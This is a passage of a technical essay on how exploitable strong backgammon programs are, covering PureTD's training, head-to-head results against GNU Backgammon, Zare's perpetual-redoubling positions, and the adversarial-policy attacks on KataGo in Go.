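JellyFish's developers claimed that even experts would find it hard to score more than 55 per cent against the program, according to Bray's newspaper column *Backgammon*. If every game counted for one point, that score would be an edge of 0.10 points per game. The claim was about a product on sale, and Bray gives no match results to support it.

In the best-known test, JellyFish played two of the world's top players in 1996. Bower (1999), in *A 20th Century History and Status Report on Backgammon*, reports that it broke even in two long money sessions, one against Mike Senkiewicz and one against Ballard. He does not give the number of games, but over 300 games the standard error would have been about 0.14 points per game, so luck could easily have hidden even an edge of 0.2 points. Nor does he say whether either player tried to steer the program into positions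 that it played badly. The sessions show that JellyFish was not easy for strong players to beat, but they are weak evidence of how much a player determined to exploit it could have won.

Bower saw one possible advantage for humans in their ability to adjust to an opponent. The commercial versions of JellyFish and Snowie did not learn from their games and always played the same way, so someone who found a weakness could keep exploiting it until the publisher changed the program. He also thought that programs were probably a little more vulnerable in matches than in money play, because they made cube decisions using rules written by people.

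### Training an adversary

A program trained only to beat one fixed opponent could play far more games than a person and might find weaknesses that no human has noticed. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains such a program against a strong backgammon program. Timbers and colleagues developed the closest method, which combines search with reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to a given opponent. In games small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly, their estimates converged to the exact value.

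In backgammon, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Fix one version of the program, including its search depth, move filter and cube rules.
2. Start the adversary from a strong network, so that it already plays well.
3. Train it on games against the fixed program, rewarding only the points it wins.
4. Add random choices or unusual starting positions during training, so that it meets backgames and long primes often enough to learn from them.
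5. Test the finished adversary from the normal starting position in new games.

A program trying to learn to exploit GNU Backgammon at 0-ply should be able to play enough games against it. Strehl trained PureTD by self-play in about 250 million games, which took 70 hours on one workstation. Games against a deeper search would be much slower.

The adversary would get useful feedback from the start, because even a mediocre player wins many games of backgammon. It would have more trouble telling a small profit from luck. A deliberate concession loses equity immediately, while the program's errors may come twenty turns later and only in some games. Small changes to the adversary's play might therefore lead it away from backgames before it learned how to profit from them.

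An adversary could beat a fixed program without steering the game into positions the program misjudges. PureTD already wins points from GNU Backgammon by making fewer errors in ordinary positions. To show that it was steering, the adversary would have to win more from the fixed program than a stronger all-round player does. Its games should also contain plays that lose equity against other opponents but gain equity against this one. Until someone runs the experiment, losses to ordinary strong programs are the best measured lower bounds on how much an opponent can win.

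### Positions that may have no equity

If some positions have no average result because the players can keep redoubling without end, the size of an error and the program's exploitability are not clearly defined in those positions.

Zare (2004) studied a position in which whoever first rolls a 6 has a huge advantage and will probably win a gammon. The following figures assume that the first 6 is worth exactly twice the stake. The player on roll gets it first with probability 36/61, so if nobody redoubles, his equity is 2 × (36/61 − 25/61) = +0.361 per unit of the stake. If he redoubles and his opponent never does, his equity rises to +0.721. But if his opponent redoubles after he misses, his equity falls to +0.220, so he would have done better not to redouble.

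Each player therefore wants to make the last redouble. With the cube on 2 and no beavers, the player on roll should redouble if the cube's limit is 4, wait if it is 8, and redouble if it is 16. The right decision keeps alternating as the limit doubles, even from 256 to 512, so these answers do not converge on a decision for a cube with no limit.

If both players always redouble, the chance that the game continues is multiplied by 25/36 each turn while the stake doubles. The possible wins and losses, weighted by their probability, therefore grow by a factor of 50/36 each turn, and both totals are infinite. Ordinary algebra still gives the player on roll an equity of about 0.5, but Zare showed that this number is meaningless. When he increased the opponent's reward for rolling the first 6 by ten per cent, the same algebra raised the equity of the player on roll to about 0.7, even though the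 change favoured the opponent.

Playing more games does not solve the problem either. Zare simulated batches of ten games, with the stake at 4 after the first redouble. About one batch in a hundred lost more than 500,000 points, and about one in a hundred won more than 260,000. The typical total got larger as he played more games, and it tended to switch between a net win and a net loss.

A fixed program could be extremely exploitable in such a position. A player who never stops redoubling and who rolls first wins an average of 2.017 times the original stake against an opponent who will redouble at most three times. If the opponent will redouble up to six times, the average is 11.315 times the stake. If neither player ever stops, there is no average result.

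Bill Kennedy and Bob Floyd wrote about perpetual redoubling in 1982. In *Are there undefined equities in backgammon?*, Chow summarises an October 2026 article in which he took the analysis further and corrected errors in his 2017 posts. He concludes that some money-game positions very likely have no defined equity, but his argument falls slightly short of a rigorous proof.

Limiting the cube removes the difficulty. Zare, in *Backgammon Ends*, proved that backgammon games end with probability 1. It follows that perfect play exists and every position has an equity when the cube is capped or the match is played to a fixed number of points. Exploitability is then well defined too, although its value may depend on the cap.

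## How much search a strong evaluator needs: results of 2019 to 2026

Several newer programs have beaten GNU Backgammon in ordinary play. Some learned from their own games, while others were trained on GNU Backgammon's evaluations or relied on a large search during play. Their results indicate how much each method contributes and provide figures for lower bounds on exploitability.

### Stochastic MuZero

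DeepMind's program MuZero learns a model of a game from experience and searches ahead in that model, but it could originally handle only games without chance. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, a version extended to games with dice. Its search splits each turn into two steps. A move leads to an "afterstate", the board before the next roll, and the roll then leads to the next position. The search samples rolls using learned probabilities. After training on backgammon, the model had 21 possible outcomes, the number of distinct rolls.

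Stochastic MuZero beat GNU Backgammon's 3-ply "grandmaster" setting, and it played better the more it searched. Schrittwieser emphasises that it used a much smaller search than GNU Backgammon, which he says searches several million positions per move. Strehl points out that it got ahead only with large searches, and that its developers did not fully account for computing time. They can both be right. A 3-ply search takes about 3.9 million evaluations before the move filter discards anything, counted in the same way as the earlier figure of 185,000 for 2-ply, so even a large search by Stochastic MuZero could be smaller. But a big network can take far longer to evaluate each position than GNU Backgammon's small ones.

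Stochastic MuZero also did not play money games with the cube, and its code is not public. In 2022 it reached GNU Backgammon's level without being given a model of the dice, but this did not show that a program could reach that level with less computing.

### PureTD's network and training

With PureTD, Strehl wanted to know how well a program could play without searching during the game. Its main network has four hidden layers and 563,000 weights, about eleven times as many weights as TD-Gammon 3.0. It has 196 inputs for the checkers and four for the cube, and no hand-made features such as hitting chances or the strength of a blockade.

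He trained it in stages, starting with a single layer of 80 units. When he widened a layer, he set the new units' outgoing weights to zero, so the larger network at first played exactly as the smaller one had. The program began with games to a single point, where gammons and the cube do not matter, then moved to cubeless money games and finally to money games with the cube. In each round it played 1,000 games against itself, calculated a target for every position and adjusted its weights.

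The full training procedure takes about 250 million games. Strehl repeated it twice from scratch, and both cubeful programs came within about 1 mEq per game of the original, so PureTD's strength was not the result of one lucky run.

### Sampled and exact targets

For about 60 million of these games, PureTD used "sampled" targets, which work much like TD-Gammon's rule with λ = 0. The program rolls once, makes its best move and trains the old estimate towards the new one. For the other 190 million, it used "exact" targets. The program finds its best move for each of the 21 distinct rolls, then trains towards the average of the resulting estimates, weighted by each roll's probability. Jacob Hilton had experimented with this method in an open-source program in 2019.

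Suppose the network values a position at +0.10 for the player about to roll. By its own estimates, his best move leads to +0.70 after any double and +0.04 after any other roll. The exact target is

6/36 × 0.70 + 30/36 × 0.04 = 0.15

so every correction moves the estimate up towards 0.15. The sampled target is 0.70 one time in six and 0.04 the rest of the time. It also averages 0.15, but five times out of six it pushes the estimate down, the wrong way.

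An exact target equals a 1-ply evaluation, so PureTD plays without search but learns with a 1-ply search. Heled had trained GNU Backgammon in a similar way, with a 2-ply search. Averaging over the next roll removes its luck from the target, but the target is still wrong if the network evaluates the following positions incorrectly.

To compare the two kinds of target, Strehl continued training from one cubeless network that was 28 mEq per game weaker than his finished version. With exact targets, the network caught up after 65 million games. With sampled targets, he tried eight learning rates, and the best one gained only 2 mEq in 358 million games. Exact targets take 2 to 18 times as long per game, depending on the code and the computer, but that does not explain the difference, since the network gained 14 mEq in its first two million games with exact targets.

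### Learning when to double

Most programs estimate equity without the cube and then apply a version of Janowski's formula. PureTD instead treats doubling as a move, and before rolling it compares the value of doubling with the value of not doubling. The value of doubling is the lower of two numbers: 1, the result if the opponent passes, and twice the value of the new position, the result if he takes.

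Andrew Lin proposed learning cube decisions through self-play in 2020, but his network received the same inputs before a player decided whether to double and after the player had decided not to. It therefore had to give both situations the same value, even when their values differed. For example, if doubling would make the opponent pass, the position is worth 1 before the decision but perhaps only 0.7 once the player has declined to double. An early version of PureTD had the same flaw and failed to double in some obvious cases. Strehl added an input that separates the two situations and a training example for every decision about whether to double. A version without these changes lost 7.6 mEq per game to PureTD.

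PureTD also beat a cubeless network of the same size that used Janowski's formula by 14.6 mEq per game (95 per cent interval 12.8 to 16.3). In one position, the player owned the cube and the opponent had two checkers on the bar. The network with the formula valued redoubling at +0.656 and waiting at +0.708, so it waited. PureTD redoubled, and in an eXtreme Gammon rollout redoubling was better by 0.042.

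Learning with the cube improved checker play as well. Strehl used GNU Backgammon at 4-ply to evaluate the decisions on which the two programs differed in 20,000 games. By its evaluations, PureTD gained 5.4 mEq per game from cube decisions and 4.0 from checker moves.

### PureTD against GNU Backgammon and Open Sage

PureTD played the following money games without search. The speeds are for one processor thread on the newer of two test machines, where PureTD made 5,640 checker decisions per second:

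| Opponent | Opponent's PR | PureTD's winnings (mEq per game) | 95% interval | Opponent's checker decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, 0-ply | 2.21 | +85.2 | 83.5 to 87.0 | 41,600 |
| GNU Backgammon, 1-ply | 1.25 | +27.2 | 25.3 to 29.0 | 1,440 |
| GNU Backgammon, 2-ply | 0.51 | −20.7 | −24.8 to −16.6 | 75 |
| Open Sage, 0-ply | 2.11 | +79.5 | 75.2 to 83.8 | 20,300 |
| Open Sage, 1-ply | 1.24 | +23.8 | 19.5 to 28.2 | 52 |

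The first two results come from ten million games each and the others from two million. Without search, PureTD therefore ranks between GNU Backgammon at 1-ply and GNU Backgammon at 2-ply in strength. It is about four times as fast as the 1-ply search and 75 times as fast as the 2-ply one.

At 0-ply, GNU Backgammon was about seven times faster than PureTD. A later rewrite of PureTD's evaluation code closed that gap on the newer machine and reduced it to a factor of two on the older one. Open Sage makes 52 decisions per second when it searches every legal move and reply. A version that discards weak moves early is more than 20 times as fast and chose the same move in 98 per cent of test positions.

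In cubeless games, a PureTD network trained for cubeless play beat GNU Backgammon by 45.8 mEq per game at 0-ply and 12.1 at 1-ply, and beat Open Sage by 36.8 and 5.9. Much of PureTD's advantage therefore comes from its better evaluator rather than its cube decisions.

### What search adds to a better evaluator

PureTD improves with search too, though it has less left to gain. Strehl measured each program's PR in 1,000 games of self-play per setting:

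| Program | 0-ply | 1-ply | 2-ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureTD | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Open Sage | 2.11 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| GNU Backgammon | 2.21 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

At 30 decisions per game, moving from 0-ply to 1-ply gains GNU Backgammon about 58 mEq per game and PureTD about 24. The search removes a similar share of each program's errors, 43 per cent for GNU Backgammon and 50 per cent for PureTD, but PureTD makes fewer errors at 0-ply.

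For PureTD, a 1-ply search takes about 90 times as long as a 0-ply decision. Enlarging the network improved play while adding much less time. A version with 1.07 million weights won 16 mEq per game against the standard one and took only 1.8 times as long per decision.

Smaller networks did worse. A version with two hidden layers lost 25 mEq per game to the standard network, and a version with one hidden layer lost 158, although Strehl stopped training both while they were still improving. The single-layer version lost more than GNU Backgammon at 0-ply, even though it has over three times as many weights as any one of GNU Backgammon's networks. Hand-made features and carefully selected training positions probably still help a small network, while a deeper one can do without them.

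When a program's PR is 0.3 or 0.4, its errors become harder to tell from eXtreme Gammon's. In one position, Black has a checker on the bar and rolls a 5-2. With a 2-ply or 3-ply search, PureTD's largest networks choose to enter with the 5 and hit a blot with the 2. eXtreme Gammon's rollouts rate the hit a blunder of at least 0.2 points. A GNU Backgammon rollout also rates hitting as worse, but only by a small margin, while PureTD's own rollouts rate it as better by about 0.1 points. Since rollouts tend to favour the choice of the program that runs them, these results do not settle which play is better.

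### Training past a plateau

Strehl stopped training PureTD when its results no longer seemed to improve. He later trained three versions for another 500 million games each, and they gained between 3 and 7 mEq per game. The main network gained 2.6, 1.6, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5 mEq in successive blocks of 100 million games. It finished 6.9 mEq ahead of the original, with an interval of 6.1 to 7.7.

He could measure such small gains because he used each sequence of dice twice, with the players swapping sides, and subtracted the estimated luck. With this method, a million games gave an interval of about ±0.3 mEq, whereas ten million ordinary games against GNU Backgammon had given about ±1.8. The method probably works especially well for two versions of the same network because they usually choose the same moves.

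Strehl thinks results can stay flat for a long time while the network still has considerable room to improve, because the games it learns from change as its evaluations change.

### Programs that learned from GNU Backgammon

The developers of Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN all report that they tried self-play first and that it stalled well below the level their programs eventually reached. According to Strehl, all three then took their training targets from GNU Backgammon.

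Open Sage has 21 networks for different kinds of position and learned from GNU Backgammon's published rollouts. At 0-ply it is not clearly better than GNU Backgammon, since the intervals for their PRs overlap. At 2-ply its PR is lower, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.43 compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for GNU Backgammon. A network can therefore learn from an older program and still play better than it at the same search depth. Open Sage's developers also tested its truncated rollouts against XG Roller++, eXtreme Gammon's equivalent, and found the two very close, with weak evidence that Open Sage's were slightly stronger.

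Lasse Hjorth Madsen's Raccoon uses a much larger network, trained to imitate GNU Backgammon's 2-ply evaluations. He reports that it won about 47 mEq per game from GNU Backgammon at 0-ply without the cube, close to PureTD's 45.8. But he played only 18,000 games, so the interval would be about ±20 mEq without a correction for luck. GNU Backgammon evaluates about 3,500 times as many positions per second as Raccoon.

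In *New Release*, Whittington (2026) announced Backgammon-NN in July as a program that had taught itself to play. He later reported that its network had reached parity with GNU Backgammon at 0-ply. The current network learned from 22.5 million positions that GNU Backgammon had evaluated at 2-ply. Whittington reports that this network, playing at 0-ply, loses 113 mEq per game to GNU Backgammon at 2-ply. Judging by GNU Backgammon's own PRs, its 0-ply play would lose about 102 mEq per game to its 2-ply play, so the claim of parity is plausible if Whittington's figure includes the cube.

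In the discussion that Whittington started, Mark Young reported a test of 1,000 matches to 11 points, in which Backgammon-NN used rollouts and GNU Backgammon used a 4-ply search. Backgammon-NN won 514 to 486, but two equally strong programs would produce a margin at least that large more than a third of the time. Young concluded that the test did not prove Backgammon-NN stronger.

These developers' experience is weak evidence that self-play has a low ceiling, because PureTD also appeared to have stopped improving when it had not. The developers of two other programs, BGBlitz and the unreleased Octopus, told Strehl that they had reached superhuman strength through self-play alone. Nobody has tested why self-play stalled in some projects and not in others. A small network cannot be the whole explanation, since Raccoon's was large. For PureTD, the experiment with exact targets shows that the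 training method can make a large difference.

A program's teacher also affects which errors it makes. A network that learns from GNU Backgammon's evaluations may learn to misjudge long primes in the same way, and an opponent could then use the same strategy against both programs. A self-taught network will not copy those errors, but long primes rarely occur in its training.

### HedgeHog and Backgammon Galaxy: developers' own figures

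HedgeHog's developer, Eran Lambooij, has published results but not his training method. He reports that HedgeHog's Fox network beat GNU Backgammon's network at 0-ply by 31.5 mEq per game, and that the premium Colossus 2.0 network beat it by 70.8. Each figure comes from ten million money games with the cube, in which GNU Backgammon's network ran inside HedgeHog's engine.

Strehl tested Fox and Aureus, the two strongest HedgeHog networks that were publicly available, against PureTD. At 0-ply with the cube, Fox lost 68.5 mEq per game and Aureus lost 47.8. Without the cube, Fox with a 1-ply search was about level with PureTD at 0-ply. These results are weak evidence about the full program because its production search is not public.

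The website Backgammon Galaxy, which offers its members analysis with a modified GNU Backgammon, tested how accurately programs estimate equity. It took 1,721 positions in which its users had blundered, and for each one compared the programs' equities without a double and after a double and a take with those from rollouts. The average differences, in mEq, were:

| Search depth | GNU Backgammon against eXtreme Gammon's rollouts | GNU Backgammon against its own rollouts | eXtreme Gammon against its own rollouts | eXtreme Gammon against GNU Backgammon's rollouts |
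|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-ply | 84.8 | 80.3 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| 1-ply | 65.3 | 61.2 | 55.2 | 53.3 |
| 2-ply | 52.2 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| 3-ply | 45.3 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| 4-ply | 43.0 | 36.8 | – | – |

Each extra ply helps less than the one before. eXtreme Gammon at 3-ply was more accurate than GNU Backgammon at 4-ply, even when measured by GNU Backgammon's own rollouts, so a better evaluator can make up for searching one ply less.

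The two sets of rollouts differed by 17 mEq on average. XG Roller++ differed from them by about 21, so neither set could reliably rank programs more accurate than that. These differences are much larger than the programs' errors in play. GNU Backgammon's 0-ply estimates of these equities are off by over 80 mEq, but its PR of 2.21 means it loses only 4.4 mEq per decision. The gap arises partly because the positions were chosen to be difficult, and partly because choosing a move requires only ranking the options correctly.

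### Head-to-head results as lower bounds

The amount any opponent wins from a program is a lower bound on that program's exploitability. PureTD wins 85.2 mEq per game from GNU Backgammon at 0-ply, so GNU Backgammon's exploitability at that setting is at least 85.2, or 83.5 using the lower end of the interval. Both figures are for money games with the Jacoby rule and each result capped at 128 points. Lambooij's 70.8 is also a lower bound, if his figures are right, but for GNU Backgammon's network inside HedgeHog's engine rather than for the complete program.

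Neither figure is an upper bound, because PureTD and HedgeHog make errors of their own and don't target GNU Backgammon's particular weaknesses. At 30 decisions per game, GNU Backgammon's PR implies that its errors lose about 133 mEq per game. PureTD's own errors lose about 48, which leaves the 85 that PureTD actually wins. A perfect player would keep the whole 133, and an opponent who also steered the game toward positions GNU Backgammon plays badly could win more.

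The same calculation gives rough estimates for the other settings:

| Program | Most that a tested opponent won (mEq per game) | Estimated winnings of a perfect player (mEq per game) |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, 0-ply | 85.2 | 133 |
| GNU Backgammon, 1-ply | 27.2 | 75 |
| GNU Backgammon, 2-ply | – | 31 |
| Open Sage, 0-ply | 79.5 | 127 |
| Open Sage, 1-ply | 23.8 | 74 |
| PureTD, 0-ply | 20.7 | 48 |
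| PureTD, 2-ply | – | 17 |

The last column assumes that a perfect player would lead each program into the same mix of positions as self-play does. It leaves out every error that eXtreme Gammon would also make.

GNU Backgammon chooses different moves at different search depths, so a bound for one depth does not apply to another. PureTD at 0-ply wins much less from GNU Backgammon at 1-ply and loses to it at 2-ply, but another opponent might still exploit the 2-ply setting. PureTD with 1-ply search has a lower PR than GNU Backgammon at 2-ply and should win about 7 mEq per game from it, but Strehl did not report such a match. Deeper search may also do little to improve GNU Backgammon's play in the rare positions that an opponent would aim for, such as long primes.

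The cap on results may hide some of the largest errors. In 30 of the ten million games against GNU Backgammon at 1-ply, the result exceeded 128 points. Strehl attributes such games to complicated backgames that neither program plays well, in which both keep redoubling. These games are too rare to affect the capped average, but an opponent who could bring them about on purpose and play them better than the program might win far more than any of these bounds.

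## Go programs beaten by adversaries, and why backgammon may differ

Nobody appears to have trained a program purely to exploit a strong backgammon program, but researchers have done this in Go. Since 2022 they have repeatedly trained adversaries that win most of their games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The original adversary plays so badly in general that a novice has beaten it.

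In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every intersection next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. There are no dice, and both players see the whole board.

KataGo learns from self-play, as TD-Gammon did, but it searches much further ahead. Its network picks out promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, concentrating on the moves that look best. Researchers measure search in "visits", each of which adds about one position to the tree.

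### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program on games against fixed versions of KataGo. During a game, the program made ordinary moves, placing a stone or passing, but it could also run KataGo's network on any position and use the output. It could not read the network's weights.

The adversary used this access to sample a reply from KataGo's network whenever its search reached a position with KataGo to move. A self-play program normally searches as if its opponent chose moves the way it does. Sampling from KataGo's network instead let the adversary plan to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

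The adversary began with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength. Timbers and colleagues had blamed the same problem for their failure in chess. Wang's team first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and deeper search as its win rate rose. They also trained the network to predict details such as who would own each intersection at the end of the game, so it could learn from losses.

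The first adversary needed about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. Go games end when both players pass, and KataGo passed while stray enemy stones still stood in its territory. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules in use, which were among those KataGo had trained on, KataGo got no points for that territory.

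The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch created a new weakness, because passing is sometimes the best move. Another adversary learned to set up positions where the patched program had to give away stones.

### The encircled group

Training a new adversary against the patched program took about 2,223 processor-days, 14 per cent of the computing used for KataGo. This adversary exploited a more serious error. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it, which decided the game. KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe, and often estimated its own chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until one move before the capture.

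Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, which used 600 visits per move, against several amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two results have a margin of error of 11 or 12 percentage points, but the adversary clearly still won most of its games.

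If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, winning 97.3 per cent of games averages 0.946 per game. Assuming the adversary plays both colours equally often, the fair value is zero, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. The most any tested opponent has won from GNU Backgammon is 0.085 points per game.

The adversary beats KataGo without being good at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary convincingly. The test slightly favoured him, because the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of his. But KataGo can beat top professionals, who would easily beat a novice, so the adversary's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

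People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

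The adversary itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The programs evidently share the weakness, but an attacker has to adapt its moves to each one.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. After another 1,155 processor-days of training, however, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

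Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The table gives results at high search settings:

| Defence | KataGo-style program tested | Visits per move | Won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions | May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
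| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final version | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries captured encircled groups, though the rings differed in size, shape and the stones inside them. People found the variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs did not reliably apply what they had learned from one variation to another.

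In each round of the second defence, an adversary trained against the latest KataGo, and KataGo then trained against that adversary. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it had faced in training. The training made new attacks harder but did not stop them. A new adversary, trained outside the nine rounds with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the final KataGo, won 81 per cent of its games against that version at 512 visits and 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

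For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. Whether a ring of stones lives or dies depends on stones far apart, so they trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant intersections directly. It reached roughly top human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but it still misjudged rings. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

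They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. A new adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo could normally have captured one stone back, but that would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo's network receives information about this rule, but the rule almost never changes the best move, and the network had not learned to apply it here. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

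### The Go programs of 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They started games from 24 positions that already contained rings and played each position 30 times against the original adversary. A purely convolutional network lost 70.4 per cent of these games, while the mixed network lost 23.9 per cent. However, they did not train the adversary further against the mixed network, and such training had broken every defence that Tseng's team tested.

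Both networks had learned from a million human games. Tseng's team suspected that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that expose its errors. But a network trained on human games also failed often, which suggests that self-play is not the only cause. Rings may be too rare in both self-play and human games for a network to learn to handle them.

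In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known imperfections of Go programs, but it cited the earlier experiments rather than running a new one. KataGo has changed since then. According to its training log, its developers uploaded the first transformer networks to the main training run in August 2026 and prepared to use them for self-play.

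No published adversary appears to have been trained against these new networks, so nobody has shown whether they are still vulnerable. The defeat of the earlier transformer suggests that changing the network alone will not remove the weakness. But KataGo has also trained for more than two more years since the last version that Tseng's team attacked.

### Search depth does not explain the difference

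The Go results rule out extensive search as the reason backgammon programs have seemed hard to exploit. KataGo lost most of its games to an adversary even when it examined ten million positions per move. GNU Backgammon's 2-ply search would examine only about 185,000 positions per move even if its move filter discarded nothing, and PureTD plays at a superhuman level without search.

More search made KataGo harder to exploit, and it would probably do the same for backgammon programs. But if search were the main protection, KataGo should have been safer than the backgammon programs. The difference has to come from the game, the training or how much effort people have put into attacking the programs.

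### Do dice remove blind spots in training?

Tesauro argued that dice make self-play games varied, and a program trained on more kinds of position should have fewer blind spots. KataGo's training games also vary, however. The program chooses its self-play moves partly at random, favouring those that its search visited most. Its developers also vary the scoring rules and draw komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 points and a standard deviation of 1.

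This variety may have been less than they intended. The forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* quotes release notes for a version that fixed a suspected limit on the diversity of self-play games. The fix came well before Wang's attack but did not prevent it.

Dice add a different kind of variety from KataGo's random choices, which still favour moves that its search rates highly. A bad roll can force a backgammon player into a position that neither side would have chosen, and such positions could expose errors that random moves in Go do not.

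But even a very large and varied set of games may contain few examples of a particular structure. KataGo had played tens of millions of games and still misjudged rings. It learned to beat the original adversary when one training game in 1,250 started from a position with a ring. Superbackgames are similarly rare in backgammon, where Michel had to add positions by hand to improve GNU Backgammon's handling of trapped checkers. It is well established that dice vary the training games, but it is a conjecture that they vary them enough to remove the weaknesses an adversary would look for.

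### Do dice stop an opponent from steering?

A Go adversary can prepare a trap over dozens of moves, and only KataGo's replies can disrupt it. A backgammon adversary also needs suitable rolls. If a plan takes ten turns and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one, it succeeds in about 11 per cent of games (0.8<sup>10</sup>).

That calculation assumes that the program's own moves do not help the opponent's plan. In Go, KataGo places the stones of the ring itself because it fails to detect the danger. A backgammon program that underrates backgames may likewise help its opponent build one by continuing to hit checkers when a better player would stop. If this raised the plan's chance of surviving each turn to 95 per cent, the plan would succeed in 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent, of games. That is about the rate needed to break even in the earlier invented example, where the opponent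 gave up 0.30 points to gain 0.50.

Dice rolls can also take an opponent part of the way to a position that the program misjudges. He can play normally until bad rolls have sent several of his checkers back, and only then aim for such a position. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of games and gains him a net 0.50 points each time. He would gain an average of 0.01 points per game without giving up equity in the opening, which is a real weakness in the program but far smaller than KataGo's.

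The dice make any single plan less reliable. How much they protect a program depends on how often its moves help the opponent's plan, and nobody has measured that in backgammon.

### Do smooth values keep errors small?

With a komi of 6.5 there are no draws, so every Go position is worth either +1 or −1 to the adversary if both sides play perfectly from there. An adversary in a winning position loses 2 units if it makes a losing move. It can then make any number of bad moves without losing more, because the position is already lost. If KataGo then misjudges the ring and loses a won game, the adversary gets the 2 units back. If the adversary's position was lost from the beginning, it never has to give up any units.

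Backgammon differs from Go in that its equities are averages over the dice, so a player who is losing can usually still lose more. An opponent who gives up 0.10 points on each of five moves needs the program to make at least 0.50 points of additional errors before he profits. A single mistake by the program usually makes up only a small part of that loss. GNU Backgammon at 0-ply loses an average of 4.4 mEq per decision in ordinary play.

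This is the strongest reason to expect a difference between the games, because it follows from how the games assign values and does not depend on any particular program. But it describes only typical positions, and an adversary would look for exceptions. For example, a checker directly behind a six-point prime cannot escape, but if the opponent opens the far end of the prime by moving one checker, the trapped checker can escape on the next roll with any 6, which comes up in 11 of 36 rolls (31 per cent).

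Small errors can also accumulate. A program that takes twenty turns to bring a prime home and loses 0.05 points on each turn loses a whole point at the original stake, or four points with the cube on 4. Averaging over dice also does not guarantee small errors in every position. In Robertie's position with a trapped checker, the hand calculation and eXtreme Gammon's rollout differed by about 1.4 points, although the true answer remains uncertain.

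A player who is already likely to lose a gammon also has less to lose from further concessions. Superbackgames often begin in such positions, so a player may lose the least by steering in the games where the programs are weakest.

### Did rollouts correct the errors that matter?

For decades, backgammon players and developers have checked programs with rollouts, which count actual wins and losses. GNU Backgammon was trained on some of the results.

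However, KataGo also had a check of this kind. Its network learns to predict who won each self-play game, and the rules determine the winner. This did not teach it to evaluate rings, because it played both sides. If one copy of a program leaves a ring in danger and the other cannot capture it, the ring survives and appears to have been safe. Similarly, in a backgammon rollout, a program that cannot bring a long prime home will let the trapped checker escape too often.

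A second program is a better check if it makes different errors. PureTD learned without eXtreme Gammon and largely agrees with it, which is good evidence about ordinary positions. In Go, though, several independently trained programs shared a weakness with rings, so agreement between PureTD and eXtreme Gammon cannot rule out a common error in superbackgames or long primes.

Human players may have been a more independent check. They questioned strange moves, played positions out by hand and told developers about weaknesses. This has removed some errors, such as the bizarre stacks that Michel worked on, but there is no evidence that it has removed most of the errors an adversary could find.

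### Has anyone tried hard enough?

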